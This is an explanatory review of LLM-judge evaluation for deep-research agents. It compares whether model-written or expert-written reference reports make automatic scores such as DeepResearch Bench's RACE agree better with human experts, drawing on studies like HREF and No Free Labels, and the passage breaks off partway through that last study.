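# Scoring AI research reports against model-written or expert-written references: which agrees better with human experts?

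## How a reference report is used in grading, and how agreement with experts is measured

Deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of research tasks with a method for scoring the reports. The scorer is usually an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to score or compare texts. Many benchmarks also supply a reference report on the same task as a standard of comparison. Some use a report by another AI system (a model-written reference), which is cheap, while others use one by a person qualified in the subject (an expert-written reference), which is slow and costly to produce. The choice matters if it changes how closely the automatic scores match human experts' judgments of the same reports.

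### Why research reports have no answer key

In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. Unlike an arithmetic problem, this request has no single right answer that a benchmark can store. It could be answered by a report that estimates total demand and tests how far the estimate depends on assumptions about income, or by one that divides older people into groups and describes the services each group would buy. In *DeepResearch Bench*, the standard example of reference-based scoring, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider a definitive answer to a complex research query almost impossible to establish.

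Experts can still say which of two reports they prefer, but it takes them a long time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026), hired specialists needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports. An LLM judge can evaluate reports in their place. Its prompt contains the task, the candidate report (the one being evaluated) and usually a list of criteria such as coverage, depth and readability. The model gives a number for each criterion, and a program combines the numbers into one score. In the pairwise version, the prompt contains two candidates and the model picks the better one.

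Designers add a reference report to address two weaknesses of a judge working without one. First, in preliminary experiments, Du and colleagues found that a judge scoring reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks, which hid real differences in quality. A second report in the prompt gives the judge a standard for comparison. Second, the judge may lack specialist knowledge. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) warns that LLM judges may miss logical leaps, misreadings and small inaccuracies that a specialist would catch. A good reference could supply the missing knowledge.

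These two purposes require different things from whoever writes the reference. An anchor needs to be a decent report and to stay the same for every candidate. If the reference is meant to supply knowledge the judge lacks, it has to be correct on those specific points, and a model-written reference may have the same gaps as the judge.

### Rival, background or source of a rubric

A reference can enter the grading as a rival. The judge scores the candidate and the reference on the same criteria, and the final score depends on both totals. Du and colleagues use

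$$S = \frac{c}{c + r},$$

where $c$ is the candidate's weighted total and $r$ the reference's. A score of 0.5 means that the judge rates the two equally.

The choice of who writes the reference can affect the ranking of candidates in only a few ways. If two candidates have totals of 8 and 6, they score 0.50 and 0.43 against a reference with a total of 8, and 0.67 and 0.60 against a weaker reference with a total of 4. Both scores rise but the order stays the same, because $c/(c+r)$ increases with $c$ for any fixed $r$. A new reference can change the winner on a task only if it changes the candidates' own totals, or if the judge gives the same reference different totals in different calls. The first is quite possible, since a judge who sees a reference with a strong section on regulation may give a candidate lower marks for leaving regulation out. When scores are averaged over tasks, a new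 reference can also change the overall winner, because $r$ affects how many points a given gap between candidates is worth on each task.

The judge can instead read the reference as background while it compares two candidates. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote such a prompt, RefEval, for answers to ordinary instructions rather than for research reports. RefEval describes the reference as effective and factually correct, and instructs the judge to check the candidates' facts against it, consider how closely each candidate matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. With a second prompt, RefMatch, the judge only decides which candidate is more similar to the reference.

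The reference itself is not scored, but its content largely determines what counts as correct and what counts as surplus. The better candidate can lose if the reference contains a mistake or omits a true and useful finding that the candidate includes. Omissions are a serious risk for long reports on open questions, because two competent authors will rarely choose the same material. The reference's style may also affect the result, particularly if the grader is instructed to reward similarity.

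In the third use, the judge doesn't see the reference. A person or a model extracts a rubric from it, which is a list of separate criteria, and the judge checks each candidate against the list. ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 questions in 75 fields, draws some of its criteria from survey and review papers by experts, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A rubric made this way still reflects the author's selection of material, but little of the author's prose style.

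*RubricAtlas* (2026) examined 3,079 Chinese financial research reports of 99 types and found that a single report covered only about half of the analytical questions belonging to its type. Taking the requirements from different reports changed the agents' scores and ranking. All of the source reports came from experts, so replacing one expert with another can change a ranking. Anyone who replaces an expert with a model therefore has to separate the effect of the kind of author from the variation between experts.

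### Pairs, correlations and levels

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones, which they collect in several ways. Du and colleagues had three experts score every report and derived preferences from the average scores. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three experts chose between two reports, and the majority choice became the human verdict. Hwang and colleagues asked for rankings of three reports, allowing ties, and split each ranking into three pairs.

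The pairwise agreement rate is the share of report pairs for which the judge and the human experts prefer the same report. Four reports on one task make six pairs, so 50 such tasks make 300 pairs. Without ties, choosing at random would give 50 percent agreement. Some studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

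Agreement rates can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, two experts agreed on 55.0 percent of pairs when a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9 percent under a more lenient rule. (The paper describes the lenient rule as half credit for such cases, but half credit on every remaining pair would raise the rate to only 77.5 percent, so the actual rule must have been more generous.) A high overall rate can also hide a complete failure on ties. The grading method of Wu and colleagues matched 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86.25 percent, but identified none of the seven pairs that humans had called a tie.

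Correlation coefficients use the scores themselves. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between two sets of scores, $x$ and $y$, comes to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores leniency, so adding a point to every one of a judge's scores doesn't change it. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the judge's ordering matches the experts'.

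Either coefficient can describe two different things. Let $X_t$ be the human scores for all the reports on task $t$, $Y_t$ the judge's scores for the same reports, and $C$ the chosen coefficient. With $n$ tasks, and with bars for each system's average over all tasks, the two levels are

$$\text{report level} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} C(X_t, Y_t), \qquad \text{system level} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}).$$

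Report-level agreement measures how well the judge distinguishes individual reports on the same task. System-level agreement measures how well it distinguishes the systems that wrote them, using each system's average score. The formulas come from earlier research on automatic summaries and translations, where the report level has several names. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) uses "summary level", *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses "sample level", and other authors use "instance level" or "segment level". The pairwise agreement rate is a report-level measure because it compares reports before any averaging.

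### A judge can rank systems perfectly and still misjudge reports

In this invented example, systems A, B and C each write one report for each of two tasks. Experts and a judge score the six reports from 1 to 10.

| | Task 1: experts | Task 1: judge | Task 2: experts | Task 2: judge | Average: experts | Average: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| System B | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
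| System C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The judge's averages are exactly one point above the experts' averages. System-level Pearson and Spearman correlation are both 1.

Agreement is weaker on individual reports. On task 1 the experts prefer both A and C to B, and on task 2 they prefer B to A. The judge reverses all three preferences. With three of six pairs wrong, the pairwise agreement rate is 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. The Pearson correlation is −0.14 on task 1 and 0.54 on task 2, averaging 0.20 at the report level. The Spearman correlations are −0.5 and 0.5, averaging zero. The system-level agreement is perfect because the judge's errors offset each other across tasks. It scores the first reports from A and C two points too low and their second reports four points too high.

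Real data show milder versions of this. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) recounts that BLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with a reference translation, correlated with human scores above 0.9 at the system level but below 0.5 for single segments. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. The median kappa for single verdicts was 0.217. The system rankings were compared by Kendall correlation, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The median was 0.667, equivalent to 30 of 36 pairs in the same order.

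System-level correlations also rest on very few data points. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems and obtained a Kendall correlation of 0.40. The correlation rose to 0.70 when they excluded one system whose reports the experts consistently ranked lower than the judge did. Report-level correlations are coarse too, because Spearman's correlation can take only four values when a task has three reports and no ties.

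The choice of systems affects agreement just as much. When Hwang and colleagues compared only a strong system and a weak one, the judge and the experts agreed on 83.7 percent of pairs, but when they compared the two strongest systems, agreement was 43.4 percent. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found the same problem with summaries. Its best estimate was that ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, has a near-zero correlation with human judgments when systems differ by the small amounts researchers usually report. A higher agreement rate on one benchmark than on another therefore does not by itself show that its references are better.

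### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

Experts disagree with one another, so a more realistic target for a judge than 100 percent is human-human agreement, the rate at which qualified raters agree among themselves. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the judge matched the experts on 51.6 percent of pairs, close to the 55.0 percent on which the experts matched each other.

A judge can look better than it is when its agreement with a panel is compared with the agreement between individual experts. Suppose that every expert independently picks the better report 80 percent of the time and that nobody declares a tie. Two experts then agree on 68 percent of pairs ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time, and a judge exactly as good as one expert matches that majority on about 74 percent of pairs. The judge exceeds human-human agreement by six points, although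 it is no better than any of the experts, because a panel's majority is less noisy than one expert's choice.

### The comparison that would isolate the author

To compare the two kinds of reference, the same LLM judge scores the same candidate reports with the same prompt, once using an expert-written reference and once using a model-written reference on the same task. Each set of scores is then checked for agreement with the same ratings from the same experts. The difference in agreement is the effect of who wrote the reference. This effect has to be measured separately for each use of a reference, because authorship may hardly matter when the reference serves as a competing report, yet matter a great deal when it is the source of a rubric.

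The result would be easier to interpret if models and experts each wrote several references per task, given what *RubricAtlas* found about single reports. The experts who rate the candidates should not be the ones who wrote the references, or the judge's scores may reflect those experts' taste rather than expert opinion in general. A run without any reference would show whether either kind helps. The analysis should also include report-level measures, where errors cannot cancel out as they do in the invented example.

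Such a study would also have to be fairly large. On their 80 pairs, Wu and colleagues measured a gap of 2.5 percentage points between their method and a plain full-report comparison, with a 95 percent interval from −3.75 to 8.75. A sample of that size could not reliably detect a difference of a few points due to who wrote the reference. No study found so far runs this comparison on full research reports. The closest controlled experiments vary who wrote the reference, but for much shorter answers, and benchmarks for full reports generally test only one kind of reference.

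## A benchmark that uses model-written references, and its test against human experts

DeepResearch Bench compares every candidate report with one that Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote on the same task. Du and colleagues also asked human experts to score a sample of the candidates, and the benchmark's scores agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Adding a reference seems to have improved agreement, but the study didn't test whether expert-written references would have improved it more.

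The benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues set the number of tasks in each field by classifying about 44,000 research requests from the logs of a chatbot with web search. PhD holders and senior practitioners with more than five years' experience then wrote the tasks. The reference reports are model-written, but *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* mistakenly describes RACE, the benchmark's scoring method, as a comparison with "expert reference reports". A reader who relied on that description would mistake the results below for evidence about expert-written references.

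### How RACE scores a report

The judge in RACE is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the scoring has four steps.

1. The judge reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights. The prompt includes a worked example about whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, where insight gets 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15.
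2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria that fit the task and gives each one a weight. For a task on how remote work affects commercial property, one criterion is whether the report covers offices, shops and industrial space. Another is whether it examines differences between cities.
3. A model removes the citations, because long or complicated citation formats can distort the scoring. The judge then receives the candidate and the reference in a single prompt. For each criterion it writes a comparison of the two reports and gives each a mark from 0 to 10.
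4. A program uses the weights to combine the marks into a total $c$ for the candidate and a total $r$ for the reference. The final score is $c/(c+r)$, usually multiplied by 100.

The judge sees only the task in the first two steps, so a different reference would not change the weights or criteria. It could affect the score only through the marks in the third step.

The prompt for that step presents the reports as two articles to evaluate. Unlike the RefEval prompt of Shi and colleagues, it doesn't label one as the reference or instruct the judge to treat its facts as correct, so an expert's report would have no special authority in RACE. If the expert had avoided a subtle error that the candidate made, the judge would still have to notice the difference and work out which report was right. This limits how much an expert's knowledge could improve the scores.

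Du and colleagues chose the references from reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote in April 2025, so the judge, the references and one of the candidates all came from the same model family.

### What the formula does to the scores

A score of 50 means that the candidate's and reference's totals were equal, and a score of 40 means that the candidate's total was two thirds of the reference's. In the main results, Gemini's agent scored 48.88. A score near 50 is expected here because the same product wrote both reports. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and xAI's Grok Deeper Search 40.24.

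The effect of a small improvement in the candidate depends on the reference:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial c} = \frac{r}{(c+r)^2}.$$

For a given $c$, this rate is greatest when $r = c$. If the candidate has a total of 8, the score rises at a rate of 3.1 points per mark when the reference also has 8, 2.8 when the reference has 4, and 2.0 when it has 2. Tasks on which the reference is about as good as the candidates therefore count most in the average, but the differences are small unless the reference is very poor.

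The formula also compresses the top of the scale. Against a reference with a total of 8, a candidate that improves from 4 to 5 gains 5.1 points, while one that improves from 8 to 9 gains only 2.9. Full marks on every criterion would score only 55.6. In *FS-Researcher*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 53.94 for the best version of their research agent, and the strongest agents they compare it with all score between 50 and 51. Weaker references would raise all these scores but slightly shrink the gaps between them, because agents that already outscore the reference would move further from the point where the formula is most sensitive.

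If the candidates' own totals stay the same, a new reference can reorder their averages only when those averages are very close. Suppose two agents have the following totals on two tasks.

| | Total on task 1 | Total on task 2 | Average score if the references have 8 and 4 | Average score if the references have 4 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 6 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Agent B | 6 | 8 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

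Agent A wins with the first set of references and agent B with the second. But the gap is only about a quarter of a point, and it decides the winner only because the agents' own totals are tied at 14. If A had scored 8.2 instead of 8 on the first task, it would win with either set.

A change in the judge's marks for the candidates has a much larger effect. Suppose the judge lowers A's total on task 1 from 8 to 7 because the reference covers a topic that A left out. With the first set of references, A's average falls from 55.0 to 53.3, a drop seven times as large as the gap in the table. If the references lowered one agent's total by a full point on every task and did not change another's, the first agent would lose about three points, more than the 1.9-point gap between Gemini and OpenAI in the main results.

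The arithmetic alone therefore has little effect on rankings. If who writes the references matters a great deal, the main reason must be that the judge assesses the candidates differently when the reference changes.

### The test against human experts

For the human study, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise, each of whom could take at most three tasks. For each of 50 Chinese tasks, three experts scored reports by four agents, which produced 600 ratings of 200 reports. The experts scored each report on the four dimensions and overall. They were given only basic scoring guidelines so that the instructions would not influence their opinions.

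Experts spent an average of 1.5 hours on each task, or about 22 minutes per report. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review takes 30 to 60 minutes even for someone with a PhD, so some of the human scores may reflect a fairly quick reading.

Du and colleagues compared the human scores with scores from the full RACE method and several altered versions. In the version without a reference, the judge used the same kind of task-specific criteria but saw only the candidate report. With the plain prompt, the judge had no criteria and was asked to give one overall score out of 10.

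| Method | Pairwise agreement | System-level Pearson | Report-level Pearson (37 tasks) | Report-level Spearman (37 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.33% | 0.995 | 0.602 | 0.591 |
| Candidate and reference in reverse order | 69.56% | 0.972 | 0.568 | 0.555 |
| Same fixed criteria for every task | 68.33% | 0.987 | 0.579 | 0.577 |
| No reference | 66.56% | 0.975 | 0.575 | 0.512 |
| Plain prompt | 58.89% | 0.989 | 0.403 | 0.438 |
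| Agreement between humans | 68.44% | – | – | – |

Full RACE had 4.8 points higher pairwise agreement with the experts than the version without a reference. The criteria appear to have mattered more, since agreement was 7.7 points higher for the version with criteria but no reference than for the plain prompt. Part of that 7.7-point gap may come from ties. A judge that gives a single mark out of 10 can easily give two reports the same mark, and a tie counts as an error unless the experts' average scores were also tied. Agreement fell by only 0.2 points when Du and colleagues removed the weights.

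The benefit of the reference also depended on the order of the two reports in the prompt. Swapping them lowered agreement by 1.8 points, more than a third of the gain from adding the reference. With the order reversed, two of the four measures (system-level and report-level Pearson correlation) were slightly worse than with no reference. This supports the point about the judge's reading, because only the order of the reports changed.

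The choice of judge had an effect of similar size. With the same references, agreement was 70.89 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, 70.78 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.11 percent for OpenAI's o3. With o3 as the judge, RACE's agreement was only 1.6 points higher than that of Gemini judging without a reference.

The gain from the reference may not appear again in a new sample. It was 4.8 points, or about 14 of 300 pairs. Du and colleagues don't give a confidence interval or report how many verdicts changed when they removed the reference. A net gain of 14 would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance if 50 verdicts changed, and would fall well short if 100 did. The six pairs on each task also come from the same four reports, so they are not independent, and the real uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies.

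### Why a second report helps

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that judges need something to compare a report with. It used an LLM judge to produce rewards while training a research agent. At first the judge scored each report on its own, marking every criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. About half of the scores were close to the maximum, which made good and poor reports hard to distinguish.

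They then asked the judge whether each report was better than, equal to or worse than one by a stronger model. Their own agent lost almost every time, so nearly all the scores were zero. Finally they adopted RACE's formula, with references written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This gave partial credit to a report that was fairly good but worse than the reference.

Xie and colleagues describe the reference report as a calibration anchor that helps keep scores comparable, not as a model answer for the candidate to imitate. They still discarded 271 of 2,498 open-ended tasks because the reference report had a low score.

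RACE's references may also help mainly as anchors, in which case there would be little reason to pay an expert to write one. An expert's reference might work better if references also supply knowledge that the judge lacks. Du and colleagues tested only two conditions, a Gemini report as the reference and no reference, so their results fit both explanations. Separating them would have required a third condition with expert-written references, and ideally a fourth with references from a weaker model.

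### Why the near-perfect correlations are uninformative

The system-level correlations are the highest figures in the human study, but they are almost no use for judging the quality of a scoring method. The plain prompt reached 0.989 even though it agreed with the experts on fewer than 59 percent of pairs. RACE without its weights reached 0.997, slightly higher than the full method.

These correlations compare only four averages for the judge with four averages for the experts. If two agents are clearly better than the other two, any judge that detects this difference will get a high correlation. The commercial agents in the main results split this way, with Gemini and OpenAI scoring about 49 and 47, and Perplexity and Grok about 42 and 40. If a second judge swapped Gemini's score with OpenAI's and Perplexity's with Grok's, it would reverse the order within both close pairs, but its scores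 would still have a correlation of 0.84 with the original ones.

The report-level correlations are more useful, and there the reference raised the Pearson correlation from 0.575 to 0.602 and the Spearman correlation from 0.512 to 0.591. However, these figures leave out 13 of the 50 tasks. For each task, Du and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently the three experts scored the four reports:

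$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + 2W}.$$

Here $B$ measures how much the reports' average scores differ from one another, and $W$ measures how much the experts differ over the same report. A negative value means that the experts' disagreements were larger than the differences between reports. Du and colleagues excluded the tasks with negative values, about a quarter of the total, because no judge can reliably match experts who contradict one another. The exclusion is reasonable, but the correlations of about 0.6 describe only the tasks on which the three experts gave a fairly clear signal.

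### Whether the judge beat the experts

RACE's 71.33 percent agreement with humans is higher than the 68.44 percent agreement between humans, and Du and colleagues treat this as a sign that RACE is reliable. The comparison is hard to interpret because the reported rates don't fit the formula in the paper's appendix.

The formula compares the judge's preferences with the experts' average scores on 300 pairs, but some of the printed rates don't give a whole number of matches out of 300. The 66.56 percent for the version without a reference would be 199.7 matches, and the 58.89 percent for the plain prompt would be 176.7. All the printed rates do fit a denominator of 900, which would give full RACE 642 matches, the version without a reference 599, and the humans 616.

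The paper doesn't explain the difference, and at least two explanations are possible:

- Du and colleagues may have compared the judge's verdict on each pair with each of the three experts separately, which makes 900 comparisons. Three experts also form three pairs of people, so agreement between humans would have the same denominator. The two percentages would then be directly comparable, and the judge would have matched an individual expert slightly more often than another expert did.
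- They may have run the judge three times, compared each run with the experts' average scores, and reported the mean. In that case the comparison favours the judge, because a panel's verdict is less noisy than one expert's.

The gap is small under either explanation, at 26 matches in 900. The results support the claim that RACE agreed with these experts about as well as they agreed with one another, but not the stronger claim that it was better than a human expert.

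### DeepConsult uses OpenAI's reports

DeepConsult, a benchmark of 103 queries mostly about business and consulting, uses reports by OpenAI Deep Research as references. According to Zhu and colleagues, an LLM judge assesses instruction-following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. The results are the percentages of wins, ties and losses, and an average score on which 5 means equal quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research won 61 percent of its comparisons with OpenAI's reports and lost 8 percent. Claude's research agent won 25 percent and lost 36 percent.

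The strength of the reference matters more for win rates than for RACE scores. If two candidates deserve totals of 8 and 6, both beat a reference that deserves 4, and both lose to one that deserves 9. Win rates distinguish them only if the reference falls between them, whereas RACE's formula puts the better candidate ahead in all three cases. A benchmark that relies on win rates therefore needs references about as good as the candidates, whoever writes them. Xie and colleagues' references were too strong for their agent, which lost almost every comparison. DeepConsult's average score reduces this problem because it can record how clearly a candidate won.

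Zhu and colleagues report scores on both benchmarks for nine systems, which form 36 pairs. RACE scores and DeepConsult's average scores put 33 of these pairs in the same order and two in the opposite order, and the remaining pair is tied on DeepConsult. Reference reports from two competing companies thus led to nearly the same ranking.

This is weak evidence that it makes little difference which company's model writes the references. The two benchmarks have different tasks, and some of the systems are far enough apart in quality that almost any method would rank them correctly. The Claude version of FS-Researcher completed only 20 of the DeepConsult queries. Most importantly, the comparison includes no human ratings, so both benchmarks could be wrong in the same way.

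### A human ranking on the same 100 tasks

Xie and colleagues later collected human judgments on all 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. Four annotators ranked reports by OpenAI, Gemini, the Chinese open-weight agent Tongyi DeepResearch and the researchers' own agent, QUEST. The annotators considered readability, insight, comprehensiveness and instruction-following together, without knowing which system wrote each report. Xie and colleagues don't state the annotators' qualifications, whereas Du and colleagues recruited people with expertise relevant to the tasks.

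The table sets the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst, beside published RACE scores for the same products.

| System | Average human rank | Version that the annotators read | RACE score | Version behind the RACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 1.83 | GPT-5.6 Sol Medium | 47.0 | 2025 version |
| Gemini Deep Research | 2.09 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
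| QUEST | 2.29 | QUEST | 48.2 | QUEST-35B |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 40.5 | Tongyi DeepResearch |

OpenAI's agent has a lower RACE score than QUEST, but the annotators ranked it first and QUEST third. This reversal may show only that OpenAI's agent improved. Its RACE score of 47.0 appears to come from an older version, since it matches the 46.98 that Du and colleagues reported in 2025. The annotators read reports from a much newer version, as Xie and colleagues could no longer access the older commercial models. The same problem affects Gemini.

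The versions appear to match only for QUEST and Tongyi. QUEST's RACE score is 7.7 points higher, and the annotators also clearly preferred it. Tongyi's average rank of 3.79 means it came last in at least 79 percent of the rankings, assuming no ties. Agreement on such an uneven pair is an easy test, since Hwang and colleagues found that their judge did far better on uneven pairs than on close ones.

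Gemini and QUEST differ by only 0.20 in average rank, so comparing them would test RACE's references much better. That test would require RACE scores for the same reports that the annotators read, and results for each task instead of the averages that Xie and colleagues published.

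## Controlled experiments on shorter answers: replacing a human reference with a model's

The experiments closest to the ideal comparison used short answers rather than research reports. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had LLM judges compare answers to ordinary instructions, and replaced human-written references with model-written ones. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of reference on finance, mathematics and reasoning questions that have a correct answer. In both studies, LLM judges agreed better with people when a person had written the reference. But in *No Free Labels*, most of that advantage came from the human references being correct, and it shrank when the judges received model-written references that experts had checked.

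### Poor references in summarisation research

Older research on automatic summaries shows that human-written references aren't always good. XSum, a widely used set of BBC news articles, uses each article's opening lines as the reference summary, although a journalist wrote them as an introduction. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, cite an earlier finding that 76.9 percent of XSum's references contain at least one word that the article doesn't support.

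References like these can make a metric misleading. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked whether summaries were faithful to their articles. XSum's references had an average faithfulness of 0.37 out of 1, while the best model scored 0.97. Across systems, the Kendall correlation between ROUGE scores and human ratings of faithfulness was −0.27, so ROUGE tended to rank the less faithful systems higher. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which had better references, the correlation was 0.54. With new references by freelance writers, the XSum correlation became much more positive.

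Model-written references can also work better than poor human-written ones. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the original references with summaries by the open-weight model Qwen1.5-72B. ROUGE's average correlation with human relevance ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.64. For BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning as well as wording, it rose from 0.43 to 0.73. Either human or model references can therefore work better, depending on how good the human ones are.

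### How HREF tested human-written references

Lyu and colleagues used 438 instructions, each with a human-written answer, in 11 categories such as brainstorming, summarisation and answering a question from a supplied passage. The instructions and answers for eight categories came from an existing dataset, and hired experts wrote those for the other three, which were scientific. For each instruction, the researchers paired answers from four models with an answer by Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, which gave 1,752 pairs. About half of the four models' answers were longer than Llama's and half were shorter, so a judge couldn't do well just by preferring long answers.

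Sixteen crowdworkers provided the human verdicts, with four annotations for each pair. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed a test on ten easy pairs. They spent about three minutes on each pair and could declare a tie. They did not see the human-written answer, so it could not influence their choices.

Lyu and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with humans by comparing its verdict with the most common verdict among three of the four annotators, then averaging the results over every possible set of three. They measured agreement between humans the same way, using the fourth annotator's verdict in place of the judge's. The two rates are directly comparable because both use panels of three.

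| Judge | All pairs: no reference | All pairs: human-written reference | Multi-document synthesis: no reference | Multi-document synthesis: human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2% | 67.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Smallest Llama | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Agreement between humans | 67.0% | – | 62.8% | – |

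The human-written reference raised agreement for three judges and lowered it for the smallest Llama. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a model must be fairly capable to use a reference properly.

The gains were small, ranging from 1.6 to 3.2 points, or about 28 to 56 of the 1,752 pairs. If adding the reference changed 300 verdicts, a net gain of 28 could be due to chance, but a net gain of 56 probably could not.

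Llama-3.1-70B slightly exceeded human-human agreement, but a judge could still score higher. If each annotator independently picked the better answer 75 percent of the time and nobody declared a tie, an annotator would match the majority of three others on 67 percent of pairs, while a judge that was always right would match it on 84 percent. The reference raised Llama's agreement by only a small part of that 17-point gap.

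Human-written references helped most reliably on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage, where agreement rose by 4 to 8 points for the three larger judges. In brainstorming, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing and both Llamas lost about three points. This suggests a reference is most useful when there is something definite to check, although other categories fit the pattern less well. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, for example, the reference raised agreement by 6.2 points on creative writing and similar tasks but lowered it by 5.0 points on fact checking. Lyu and colleagues leave the reference out for brainstorming and summarisation in their final benchmark.

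Multi-document synthesis is the category closest to research reports, though its tasks are much simpler. One task is to decide whether a restaurant would suit a date night, given reviews from two websites. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B did better with the human-written reference, while GPT-4-Turbo and the smallest Llama did worse. The reported rates are consistent with a sample of 100 pairs from 25 instructions, so the changes amount to about two to five pairs, which is too few to show whether the reference helped.

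### Replacing the human references with GPT-4-Turbo's

Lyu and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the references. All four LLM judges agreed with the annotators more often when the reference was human-written. The paper's text doesn't give the size of this difference, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy a benchmark would lose by using model-written references. For the smallest Llama, human-written references lowered agreement compared with using no reference, and GPT-4-Turbo's lowered it further.

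Two simpler measures showed the opposite result, agreeing with the annotators more often when GPT-4-Turbo had written the reference. One was ROUGE. The other used a small language model, RoBERTa, to convert each text into a list of numbers, then scored how similar the lists were.

The likely reason is that these measures can only pick the answer that most resembles the reference. Lyu and colleagues note that models' answers resemble one another in style and sentence structure more than they resemble human writing. When a person writes the reference, a chance similarity in phrasing can determine which of two model-written answers is closer to it. A reference in the same style as the candidates reduces this problem, so the comparison depends more on content. Resemblance to GPT-4-Turbo may also have been a rough sign of quality, because many of the 32 models that wrote the candidates were weaker.

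An LLM judge can use the reference to check a fact or a format and doesn't have to choose the text closest to it. A human-written answer is more likely to contain something the judge would not have produced itself. The improvement Xu and colleagues found with model-written summaries also came from similarity measures, so it is weak evidence about references for LLM judges.

This experiment tested references from only one model, GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the judges. Shi and colleagues later reused some of the data in their own experiments on references.

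### Judges preferred the models' answers to the human ones

Lyu and colleagues also asked the judges to compare the models' answers directly with the human-written ones. All four strongly preferred the models' answers, even though three of them had given better verdicts when they had the same human-written answers as background.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to style, and think the judges may have overlooked strengths such as correctness. That is plausible, but the annotators never compared the human-written answers with the models', so the judges may sometimes have been right. Annotators in the study by Zhang and colleagues rated the best model's news summaries about as highly as those by freelance writers.

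This result matters for RACE, whose judge scores the reference as a competing report. If experts' reports replaced the Gemini reports, the judge might score them low for style and overlook the experts' knowledge. *HREF*'s results suggest that an expert-written report would be more useful if the judge received it as background and were told to check the candidates against it.

### No Free Labels tests whether answers are correct

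Krumdick and colleagues studied whether a judge can tell if an answer is correct, which is a narrower question than overall preference. They built BFF-Bench, a set of 80 conversations with two business or finance questions each. Financial professionals wrote all 160 questions and their reference answers.

In one example, Abigail leases telephones for two years and makes payments of \$3,000, \$9,000 and \$9,000. The question is how the lease affects her accounts after the first nine months. The reference spreads the \$21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of \$7,875 for the nine months. She has paid only \$3,000 by then, so her accounts must also show the \$4,875 she still owes.

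Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chatbots. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers to these questions, but 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The researchers rewrote the references and checked them by hand.

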